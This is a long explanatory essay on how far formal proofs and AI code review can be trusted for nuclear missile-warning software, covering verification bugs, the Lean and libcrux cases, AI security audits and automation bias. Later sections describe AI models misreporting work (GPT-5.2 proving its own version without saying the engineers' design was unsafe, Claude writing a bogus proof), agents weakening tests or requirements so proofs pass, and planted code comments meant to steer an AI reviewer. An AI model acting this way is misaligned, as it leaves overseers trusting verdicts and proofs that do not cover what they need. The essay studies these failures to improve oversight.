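| Unproved code linking the system to the network, disk and other resources | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A proof still passed after the researchers disabled a safeguard |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. It also deleted part of its old saved data before safely storing the new version, so a crash at the wrong moment lost both. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages over a protocol that can drop or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one. In a warning center, a similar fault could replace the current missile count with an earlier one.

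Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made a server crash or hang, which operators would probably notice. Others were harder to detect. For example, if Verdi's server briefly failed to open its saved data while restarting, it treated the data as nonexistent and answered requests as though the earlier operations had never happened.

Whether both specification bugs count as bugs depends partly on what the developers intended. IronFleet's code processed each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. The developers replied that they knew the specification omitted this protection, which was not part of the guarantee they had set out to prove. They were entitled to choose a narrower guarantee, but a user who expected the broader one could easily have misunderstood the proof.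 The other bug was a mistake in a check that was supposed to confirm that a photo existed once a related post had appeared. The check tested for the post again instead, so it always passed.

Fonseca and colleagues searched the proved protocols for mistakes for more than eight months and found none, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to program. They did find that one function generated from proved code could run out of memory and crash a server if another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

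### A compression program and the software beneath it

A more recent case shows the same pattern. In early 2026, AI agents converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved the result correct. The main theorem, as the Lean project presented it in June 2026, is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original data, as long as the data are within a set size limit. The theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. The agents' program also passed the library's test suite, which is some evidence that it compresses files.

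kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program in April. An AI agent, which did not know that the code was verified, ran it more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the proved code but two flaws outside it.

One flaw was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It accepted the file size given in an archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could crash the program.

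The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. The largest number it could hold was 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if a program requested that many bytes, the sum wrapped around to 23, like a car's odometer. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more than that, overwriting other data in memory. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so a proof about the compression code could not reveal this flaw.

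The experiment is good evidence that the proved code handles memory safely. It provides less evidence about whether the output is right, because its tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors.

### Mistakes in the proof tool or the compiler

A bug in a proof tool could in principle invalidate every proof the tool has checked. To reduce this risk, designers leave the checking to a small program, called a kernel, that people can examine closely. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and others that he had never seen such a bug spoil anyone's work, but had many times seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties do so. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) likewise calls bugs in proof tools far rarer than the other problems.

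In July 2026 the Lean project fixed two kernel bugs within a week. Either one could have made the kernel accept a proof of any false statement. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a researcher found the first with the help of an AI model. The second came to light when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. In the release notes for the second fix, the project recommended that users who check possibly dishonest proofs also update their external checker.

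Kumar's false proof passed both the Lean kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently in a different language. According to the Lean project's postmortem, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two checkers. A third checker had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design. The independent checker still helped, since a false proof needed a second bug to get past it.

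These bugs do not overturn Paulson's observation. Both required a person or an AI system to construct an unusual proof that bypassed Lean's normal route to the kernel. An engineer writing a proof in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger either one. The bugs matter more when the proof comes from someone with a reason to cheat, or from an AI system that has learned to get proofs accepted.

Even a valid proof may describe code that differs from the code that runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example from September, involving a Lean function that extracts part of a text string. For one byte at an enormously distant position, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The security firm used both results in one proof to conclude that an empty string equals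 a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean then accepted a few lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The trick worked only with an optional feature that runs compiled code as part of a proof, and Lean listed that feature among the proof's assumptions, where a careful reader could have spotted it. But the mismatch could also affect an ordinary program. An engineer might prove that the program handles the empty string correctly and then run a version that receives the whole text.

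One remedy is to prove the compiler correct, as the developers of CompCert, a C compiler, did for much of it. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Later accounts differ on where CompCert's bugs were. According to kirancodes.me, they were in the unproved front end, which reads the source code, and none were found in the proved optimization stages. Goldweber and colleagues mention two that came from an incomplete specification. The two accounts may describe different bugs, and neither attributes any to a faulty proof.

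### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026 Cryspen and Symbolic Software argued in public over what the word "verified" covers. Cryspen develops libcrux, an encryption library whose core parts it describes as formally verified. On 5 February Symbolic Software published *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), which reported new security flaws and recalled a bug from the previous November that had made libcrux produce wrong results on some types of computer without any error message. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had fixed the bug quietly.

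Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) and took responsibility for the November bug. It was in backup code for certain processors, and his test machines never ran that code. He wrote that another of the flaws was in an unproved wrapper around older code, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He also stressed that users still had to trust the compiler, the proof tools and every unproved part.

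Symbolic Software answered with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which describes three mistakes. The first was in the specification of a rounding step. To divide and round to the nearest whole number, a program first adds half the divisor. The specification added 1,664, the right amount for a different step that divides by 3,329. For example, dividing 0 by 2 gave 832 instead of 0. Another part of the specification left out a conversion between two ways of writing the same data. The third mistake was a proof's supporting claim that 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

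Nobody had noticed because the proof assistant was not checking the relevant proofs. Such tools let engineers mark a statement as accepted for now and return to it later. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's default settings accepted slow or unfinished modules this way, and no automated process ever turned on the full check. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module with the false claim as fully verified.

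Symbolic Software itself found that the running code performed both of the wrongly specified steps correctly, so Bhargavan's statement holds if "code" means the program that users run. But the statement's critics have the stronger argument about the word "verified". A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch between the correct program and the wrong specification, so the documentation was wrong to present those modules as verified.

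*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a Symbolic Software paper last revised in June, counts 13 flaws in total. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications or proofs. A comparison with Amazon's verified encryption code found the same types of failure, which Amazon managed differently, through its documentation and by running its proofs automatically. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extended the criticism to the tool that translates Cryspen's code for a proof assistant to check.

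### How well proved code has held up

Bhargavan's strongest evidence comes from an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines that computers can run. In nine years, the developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, about 1,800 lines that had not been proved correct. Bhargavan has an interest in the method's reputation, but the pattern matches what Fonseca and colleagues found as outsiders. They also looked at known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many protocol bugs, while the verified systems had none.

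Some of this advantage may arise because specialists wrote most of these programs, working slowly and thinking hard about each part. Their code might have had fewer bugs than usual even without a proof. Still, verification helps reviewers no matter who wrote the code, because they can spend most of their time on the specification and the small unproved parts, where nearly all the known bugs have been.

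Program size is less of an obstacle to proof than it was. Smith wrote in 1985 that proofs could handle programs of up to several hundred lines. The three systems in the 2017 study had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each, including their proofs. NORAD's 427M system had more than 10 million instructions, so proving a whole warning system correct would still be a far larger task.

### Why no tool can check every program

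Alan Turing's 1936 work shows why no tool can correctly check every program automatically. Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any program, whether it will ever raise an alarm. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on Contrary's own code. If the checker predicts an alarm, Contrary stops without raising one, and if it predicts no alarm, Contrary raises one. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

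Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs. Real computers also have limited memory, so a tool could in theory check every state a program can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

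In practice, every automatic tool misses some errors, warns about errors that are not there, or sometimes fails to reach an answer. Proof assistants avoid this problem by having a person or an AI system find the proof, so the tool only has to check it, which is easier.

Analyzers, which search code for errors without running it, usually either miss some errors or give needless warnings. Suppose a program divides by *y* × *y* + 1, where *y* is between −10 and 10. An analyzer that tracks only the range of each value multiplies the two ranges and calculates that *y* × *y* lies between −100 and 100. Adding 1 gives a range of −99 to 101, which includes zero, so the analyzer warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is needless, because a square is never negative. But an analyzer that always allows for the widest range will not miss a real division by zero, and computer scientists call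 such a tool sound.

Another analyzer might follow each loop for only the first 1,000 rounds. It would give fewer needless warnings, but it would have passed the Patriot missile system's faulty clock. The clock counted tenths of a second, so 1,000 rounds would have covered only 100 seconds, and the error became dangerous only after many hours.

If a sound analyzer gives no warning, engineers can rule out the kind of error it looks for, as long as its assumptions hold. They learn much less when an unsound analyzer gives no warning, because it can miss errors. But engineers who get hundreds of needless warnings from a sound tool may start dismissing warnings without reading the code, and so miss the real errors.

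### The program, the model and the world

Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford University, presented his paper at a symposium in Budapest on unintentional nuclear war. He concluded that people should not feel safer just because somebody had proved the computers that control nuclear weapons correct.

Smith argues that before people write a program, they form a model of the part of the world it will deal with. The model includes only what they think matters. A traffic light, for instance, may detect vehicles by their metal, so it can miss a bicycle. Engineers write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, but it doesn't compare the model with the world. Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

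Smith's main example was the 1960 radar alarm. A specification based on the designers' model would not have mentioned the Moon, so the program would have passed a proof of correctness. Simulations have the same weakness, because designers build them from a model too. Smith thought proofs were useful because writing one forces designers to make their model explicit, but he regarded them as a supplement to experience in real use. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

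Ladkin (1996) argues in *Limiting Program Verification* that Smith's conclusion is too sweeping. Some programs do pure mathematics, such as finding the largest number that divides two others. Their specifications describe the mathematics directly, so there can be no gap between model and world. A description can also omit details without distorting anything. The statement that a jacket is red is true whether or not it mentions the jacket's size. Ladkin also argues that designers must have some access to the world apart from their models, or they couldn't tell whether a model was any good. They can sometimes use that access to describe the world directly in the specification.

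These objections refute the claim that no system can ever be proved to do what people want, but they do not show that a missile-warning system can be. Ladkin agrees that requirements are the weak point, and he lists the early-warning system among the cases where nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the system does what its users intend.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, whose outcome logic alone cannot guarantee. He concluded that verification could not be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, even in theory.

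Fetzer's argument made many computer scientists furious. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, critics wrote that he had misrepresented the field's goals, because its researchers were not promising an absolute guarantee. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, pointed out that machine failure is not the usual reason that programs miss their specifications. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gave a short refutation. If a specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step.

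That refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but only by using a specification that rules nothing out, like the one at Notional Finance. Ladkin's 1996 paper more usefully argues that engineers can prove that either the hardware has failed or the program does what it should. If the result is wrong, they then know to replace a part and leave the code alone. Fetzer's concern was still justified for the false alarms of June 1980, because the communications software could have met such a specification while a faulty chip sent reports of 2,020 missiles.

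Machine failures are rare enough that Smith's argument matters more in practice. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment on independently written programs, later reached much the same view, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" (quoted by egdaylight). A more recent column in CACM, the journal that published Fetzer, concedes that the early hope for mathematical certainty was unrealistic but argues that verification can still, at a cost, justify great confidence.

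### Writing a specification for an attack

A warning program should report an attack when, and only when, enemy missiles are on their way. Nobody can prove that a program meets this specification, because the program receives only measurements. Engineers have to replace "enemy missile" with something they can calculate, such as an infrared source above a certain brightness that accelerates like a rocket and is heading for North America. They could then prove that, for every possible set of readings, the program applies this rule within ten seconds. The proof would not show that the rule correctly identifies missiles, because that depends on facts about rockets, sunlight and clouds.

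Past failures show what such proofs might have prevented.

| Failure | What engineers might have proved | Would the proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moon echoes, 1960 | The program applies its rule to every echo | No, the rule did not allow for the Moon |
| Sunlit clouds, 1983 | The program applies its rule to every bright spot | No, the sunlight looked like a missile |
| Test scenario, 1979 | Test data cannot reach the live display | Possibly, if the proof covered every connection |
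| Faulty chip, 1980 | Line tests always report zero missiles | No, the proof would have assumed a working chip |
| Patriot clock, 1991 | The timing error stays small however long the system runs | Yes, because the attempt to prove it would have failed |

Whether a proof would have caught the Patriot fault depends on its assumptions. If engineers had assumed that the system would never run for more than eight hours, as its designers expected, they could have proved the program correct and the missile would still have got through. They would at least have had to write down the eight-hour limit.

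Proofs are therefore most useful for the parts of a warning system that move and separate data, where people can state exactly what they want. Reviewers need other methods to check the rule for recognizing missiles. They can look for harmless objects that satisfy the rule and for missiles that do not. They can also replace the program with a deliberately useless one, such as one that never raises an alert, and confirm that the proof fails.

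A trained filter is even harder to prove correct, because its developers have no written rule to prove anything about. If they required it to give every track in the archive the same label that the crews gave it, a program that stored the archive and looked up each answer would meet that specification but be useless for the next launch. Developers might be able to prove narrower properties, such as that a brighter plume never lowers a track's score, but this would not establish that the filter recognizes missiles.

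The people who use a warning system may want different things from it. Smith described how a public wish for peace could pass through the President, the Pentagon and several contractors until a technician had to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do what the technician intended and still not do what the President wanted. If engineers proved that a filter met a specification for regional warning, which allows more false reports, and the military then used the filter for nuclear warning, the proof would still be valid, but for the wrong specification.

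## When AI checks the software

A proof can't reveal what its specification leaves out, but someone who reads the specification alongside the code might notice. Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, now do some of this reading. Developers run them as agents that can open files, run programs and act on the results, so one model can search a lot of code with little supervision. How far a military could trust such a search depends on whether the model reports a fault or finds none.

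### What AI audits found in 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An attacker could use them to run code on almost any server running PHP, without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, during an OpenAI-funded audit. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using the same model, a Google model and its own tool. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) calls the find one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date.

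There were other successes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes how Adam Kues, a security researcher, used a version of GPT-5.6 that July to find serious flaws in the core of WordPress, which runs many websites. An anonymous attacker could exploit them on a standard installation. In May, Calif had used Anthropic's Claude to find a 21-year-old PHP flaw.

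AI has also sped up older methods such as fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), preparing to fuzz a new program used to take a skilled researcher weeks and now takes a day or less.

These results are impressive because people had used and inspected this code for years, but the people running the audits also contributed a lot. Calif said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. For the May audit, it gave Claude about 20 past security advisories on one PHP function and turned them into a list of the kinds of mistake to look for. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* says the bug behind October's exploits was two years old and had stumped human developers. If so, much of the achievement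 was showing what an attacker could do with the bug.

A successful audit can also miss serious faults. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Wiz with reporting two critical PHP flaws and Calif with identifying one of them. Calif's audit seems to have missed the other. Calif wrote that no model can yet find every bug from simple prompts.

### What a review leaves behind

An AI review can involve several steps, and each leaves something different for a person to inspect.

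| Step | What a person can inspect | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | A log of the files the model opened | The model had the code, but may have misunderstood it |
| Proposing a fault | A line of code and an explanation | A lead, which may be wrong |
| Running a test that fails | An input that anyone can run again | The program misbehaves on that input, if the expected answer is right |
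| Running tests that pass | The tests and their results | The program gives the expected answers on those inputs |
| Writing a specification and a proof | Both files, and the proof assistant's result | The program meets that specification under its assumptions |
| Reporting no errors | A verdict and a log of the search | The search ended without a finding |

A failing test is strong evidence because engineers can check it without trusting the model that wrote it. If a model reports that a warning program displays one missile when every sensor reading is empty, an engineer can run the program with empty readings. If the screen shows "1", that confirms the fault, regardless of how the model found it.

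An engineer can't confirm a result of "no errors found" by rerunning it. A model might return that result for a sound program, for a faulty program it analyzed incorrectly, or for one whose faulty file it never opened. The result's usefulness depends on how often the model detects faults when they exist.

Suppose half of a system's software updates contain a serious fault, and the AI reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of the sound ones. Bayes' rule then gives the share of approved updates that are faulty.

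| Faulty updates the reviewer detects | Faulty updates among those it approves |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 75% | 22% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 25% | 45% |

With a detection rate of 25 percent, approval lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 50 to 45 percent. The detection rate can't be calculated from the PHP and WordPress discoveries, because nobody knows how many faults the searches missed.

False reports are also a problem. Trail of Bits warns that without strict rules on what counts as a finding, an agent will "generate mountains of noise with high confidence". For instance, it may report crashes that happen only when someone calls the program in a way its documentation forbids.

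But a strict rule can exclude real faults. In 2017, PHP's developers decided to stop treating memory errors in the function unserialize, which rebuilds stored data, as security vulnerabilities. They reasoned that nobody should use the function on data from untrusted sources. A reviewer that followed this policy would have dismissed the kind of bug that Calif asked Claude to look for nine years later.

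### What the Pentagon uses and tests

The Pentagon has said much more about AI in ordinary software work than about AI that checks nuclear systems. In February 2026 it asked companies for AI coding tools that it could provide across the department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon seeks AI enabled coding tools*. The Pentagon said in the request that its developers lacked standard access to tools common in industry. The request doesn't show which tools any program office now uses.

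In September, the Department of War issued rules to the whole department in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, quotes the instruction as classing AI-generated code as "unverified input". Such code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. If engineers later learned that one version overlooked a type of fault, they could use these records to find the programs it had tested.

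As Harper describes them, the rules are clearer about AI that writes code than about AI that reviews it. The person who approves a critical change could still rely mostly on a second model's verdict that the change contains no errors. That verdict is also unverified input, and it is harder to test than the code.

The military has shown the most interest in AI that looks for security flaws, particularly Anthropic's Mythos model. On 6 May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the whole government had to examine what Mythos could do and patch its networks before adversaries gained the same ability. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported his remarks and noted that President Trump had ordered the government in February to stop using Anthropic's products. Michael said the interest in Mythos was separate from the Pentagon's effort to replace Claude.

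Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports on a test that Anthropic conducted with US intelligence agencies. An unnamed official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner had made the stronger claim that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", which he attributed to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment. The official's account is safer to rely on, since Warner spoke only briefly and was repeating what he had heard.

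Neither account names a nuclear system. "Almost all" classified systems could include parts of NC3, but that is a guess. The test also differed from checking a missile filter. A model that looks for ways to break into a computer may find every unprotected connection and still miss that the filter discards a certain type of launch.

A military that builds its software reviews around one company's model could lose access to that model between updates, and would then have to measure a replacement's detection rate from the beginning. In June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company complied by disabling them for all its customers. Replacements do exist, according to more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives quoted by the Associated Press, who told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws but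 not uniquely so.

### Four bugs in a payment system

Measuring how many faults a model misses requires knowing where the faults are. In July 2026, Category Labs, a company that is trying to prove that the Monad blockchain's software is correct, described trials with known faults. A blockchain is a shared record of payments kept by many computers. Monad's computers agree to include a payment before they calculate the payer's latest balance, so its designers reserved part of each balance for fees. A mistake in that reserve could stop the system.

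The engineers knew of four bugs in this and a related feature. In June they gave the faulty designs or code to Claude Opus 4.8, at a high-effort setting, and asked for an ordinary review.

| Bug | Result of ordinary review |
|---|---|
| The design protected only the sender's reserve, although a payment could also drain another account | Missed |
| After a user raised the reserve, the system could accept payments that could not cover their fees | Found |
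| The code read a balance without recording that its result depended on that balance | Missed in repeated trials |
| The code used the address of one block of memory to read the next, which the rules of C++ forbid | Missed, despite a hint about the type of bug |

The reviews were of some use, since Claude found a different and perhaps subtler bug in the first design. In the third, the only fault it reported in the code was not real. In March, Category Labs also tried other models on the second bug. GPT-5.4 found it, an earlier Claude missed it, and a Gemini model missed it and reported faults that did not exist.

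One in four is a poor estimate of how many bugs a model would find in general, because four bugs are too few and the company had reason to choose bugs that reviews miss, since it was writing about what proofs can add to AI review. Anthropic has also released newer models since the trial, though progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 found the second bug, which its predecessor had found only with a proof attempt, but missed the first, which the engineers thought was simple. The engineers could not rule out that the newer model's training data included discussions of the second bug.

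The fourth bug looks harmless. In a small demonstration program, the engineers set a number in one block of memory to 123, then overwrote it with 0 by writing past the end of the neighboring block. C++ allows compilers to assume that programs never do this, so the compiler kept using the old value. The program returned 123 even though the memory held 0, the value a reviewer following the code step by step would expect. The compiler gave no warning, even with extra warnings switched on.

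### How a faulty program passes an AI review

Claude missed the third bug because it had only the code and the design document. Another team had just changed what the program had to record whenever it read a balance, and had not explained the change well to the other teams. The code looked correct to anyone who did not know about the change.

In a warning system, the missing fact may not appear anywhere in the software. A reviewer could not have learned from the Patriot's clock code that crews would leave the system running for 100 hours. Secrecy adds to the problem. The Pentagon forbids its staff to enter non-public code into unapproved AI tools. The rule is sensible, but even an approved tool may lack access to the sensor data or intelligence that would expose a mistake.

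Tests can repeat their author's misunderstanding. An AI tool that tested the Patriot software from its design documents might well have tried only runs of a few hours, which the software would have passed. The problem is worse if the tool works out the expected answers by reading the program. If the program wrongly counts one missile twice, the tool may record "2" as the correct answer, and the test will then fail when someone fixes the bug.

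Tests from another source can also miss faults. Ron and colleagues studied 48 AI-written programs, and the initial tests missed faults in 21 of them.

A model that writes proofs can make a different mistake and prove something other than what its users wanted. Suppose the specification for a warning program requires an alert within ten seconds whenever a track meets the criteria for a missile. The program is too slow when there are many tracks, so the proof fails. An agent told to make the proof succeed could speed up the program, or it could add the condition "if there are fewer than 100 tracks" to the requirement. The proof assistant would accept a proof of the changed requirement, but the program could still fail in a mass attack.

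In a milder case in January 2026, engineers at Category Labs asked GPT-5.2 to extend an existing proof to a new feature. The model devised its own version of the feature and proved that version safe. When the engineers asked it to compare this version with their design, it correctly described its own as stricter but did not mention that theirs was unsafe. Once they asked for a counterexample, a case in which their design would fail, it found the flaw on the first attempt. Until then, anyone who heard that the feature had a valid proof could easily have thought the proof covered the engineers' design.

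The wording of a request can also change the verdict. For the third bug, Category Labs gave Claude a formal specification of the faulty code and asked for a detailed sketch of a proof. Claude missed the bug and wrote a bogus proof. When the engineers asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, Claude found the bug. Claude could build on its first attempt, and one case is not enough to tell how common this is. Still, asking for a proof rather than a counterexample suggests that the code is correct.

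Comments in the code could mislead a model that reviews it. A comment that reads "the radar software has already checked this value" may be out of date, or an attacker may have written it to discourage a closer look. Engineers can have the model review a second copy without comments and compare the findings. They would need both reviews because accurate comments provide useful context.

Training can create a further bias. Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that a human or automated grader marks as good. If the grader only checks whether tests pass, a model can earn the reward by weakening the tests instead of fixing the program. Kues removed the version history from the code in his WordPress search to prevent a similar shortcut.

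Rewards also affect when a reviewer stays silent. Imagine that a model gains one point for reporting a real fault, loses *c* points for a false report, and gets nothing for saying nothing. If it thinks a suspected fault is real with probability *p*, reporting it gains points on average only when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

With a one-point penalty, the model scores best by reporting any error that is more likely than not to be real, and a nine-point penalty raises that threshold to 90 percent. The higher threshold would annoy engineers with fewer false alarms, but the model would report "no errors found" even when it estimated an 85 percent chance of a serious fault. Reviewers of warning software would want to hear about much weaker suspicions, so a model trained for ordinary commercial work may have the wrong threshold.

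### Finding all of twenty faults

A high detection rate for each fault does not mean that the model will find them all. Take a program with 20 serious faults and a checker that finds each with probability 0.95. If the detections are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the checker misses at least one of the 20 serious faults 64 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99.7 percent chance of finding each one.

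Independence here means that finding or missing one fault does not change the chance of finding another. Real faults often have a common cause. If all 20 came from one misunderstanding, the checker might find either all of them (a 95 percent chance) or none (a 5 percent chance). The average number of missed faults would still be one, the same as if the faults were independent.

Running the checker again may not catch the faults it missed, because runs of the same model are not independent. If two runs were independent, each fault would have only a 1 in 400 chance of escaping both, and the chance of finding all 20 would rise to 95 percent. Category Labs could not get Claude to find the third bug in repeated ordinary reviews, so more runs of the same kind would probably have added little.

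Two separate reviews can at least help to estimate how many faults remain. Category Labs mentions a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch and mark some frogs, release them, catch a second group and count how many have marks. For software, if one review finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six of these are the same, the estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The reviews found 16 different faults between them, which leaves about four of the estimated 20. Category Labs cautions that this estimate also depends on the reviews being independent. If the program has another ten faults that neither reviewer can recognize, the estimate will still be 20, but 14 faults will remain. Two reviews that use the same model, or models with similar weaknesses, are likely to give an estimate that is too low.

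### Testing the tester

Engineers can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting faults in a copy of the program and counting how many the reviewer finds. They should also include fault-free copies, to measure how often it reports faults that do not exist. If the reviewer finds all of 100 planted faults, then by the rule of three, its miss rate is below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. At a miss rate of 3 percent, it would still have only a 54 percent chance of finding all 20 faults in the earlier example.

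A bigger problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, since somebody had to think of them. Category Labs' third bug, which came from two teams changing the program at the same time, would be hard to invent. Old bugs are more realistic but may be described in a model's training data. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* makes a similar point about security tests, many of which rely on documented flaws. The company therefore also tests models on current products with no planted bugs. These tests show whether a model can find new faults but give no detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the products contain.

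Engineers must also keep the planted faults out of the real system. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 began when test data reached live screens, so a copy of a warning program with planted faults should run on a computer with no connection to the live network.

When a model writes proofs, a separate proof assistant should check them. A confident explanation will not get a false proof accepted, although the Lean bugs of July 2026 showed that an unusual proof can sometimes exploit the checker. Engineers should also list every assumption, prevent the model from editing the specification, and repeat the full check after each update. For example, Category Labs proved a simplified form of an earlier version of the code that runs payments in parallel, but that proof does not cover changes since February 2025.

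People then have to judge whether the specification describes the right behavior. Category Labs argues that this is increasingly the hard part, because models have become good at writing the proofs. Before attempting a proof, the company asks a model for counterexamples to the specification, corrects the design, and asks again. This saves time, because an agent may spend days trying to prove a false statement. The counterexamples also give people concrete cases to discuss. An officer who can't read a formal specification can still say whether a program should issue a warning when a missile launch appears on infrared but not on radar.

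Using different tools to write and check the code reduces the chance that both make the same mistake, though models from different companies share many errors. The checking model should receive the specification without the author's explanation of why the code is correct. Fuzzing and conventional analyzers don't depend on a model's judgment, but they mostly find crashes and other general errors and can't detect a bad rule for recognizing missiles.

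A language model may help with that rule because its training data covers much of the world outside the program. A current model could easily suggest the Moon if asked what else could return an echo to a powerful radar in Greenland, which a proof assistant would never do. Physicists and radar engineers could then check the suggestion by calculation or experiment. This use of AI relies on what the model finds, so an incomplete list is still useful as long as nobody treats it as complete.

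## What operators do with a warning or an all-clear

A duty officer has to decide whether to believe a warning system's reports, whatever engineers have concluded about the system. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can cause two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong alarm or instruction, such as passing a false missile alarm up to superiors. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine reported nothing, which in missile warning would leave a real launch unreported.

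Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people ignore a real alarm after many false ones. NORAD's conferences examined 147 possible threats up to June 1980. None was an attack, so officers had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) also cites evidence that people distrust a system after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable.

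Crews who sort thousands of tracks a month are probably the most prone to alarm fatigue, because nearly everything they see is harmless. For a president, the bigger danger is too much trust, because an attack warning may be the first they have ever received and would reach them only after several people and machines had let it through. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

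### Students with an unreliable assistant

Much of the evidence on automation bias goes back to flight-simulator experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who published the best-known one in 1999. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about modern cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

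Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

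Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. On average, they estimated that the aid was about 82 percent reliable, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

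The aid still raised overall correct responses from about 84 in 100 to 89. But for a warning crew, a few rare events matter far more than the rest. To see how a filter might affect crews' responses to those events, suppose it misses 1 launch in 100 and crews are as attentive as Skitka's students.

| Arrangement | Launches missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Crew with no filter | 300 |
| Filter, and a crew that checks as carefully as before | 3 |
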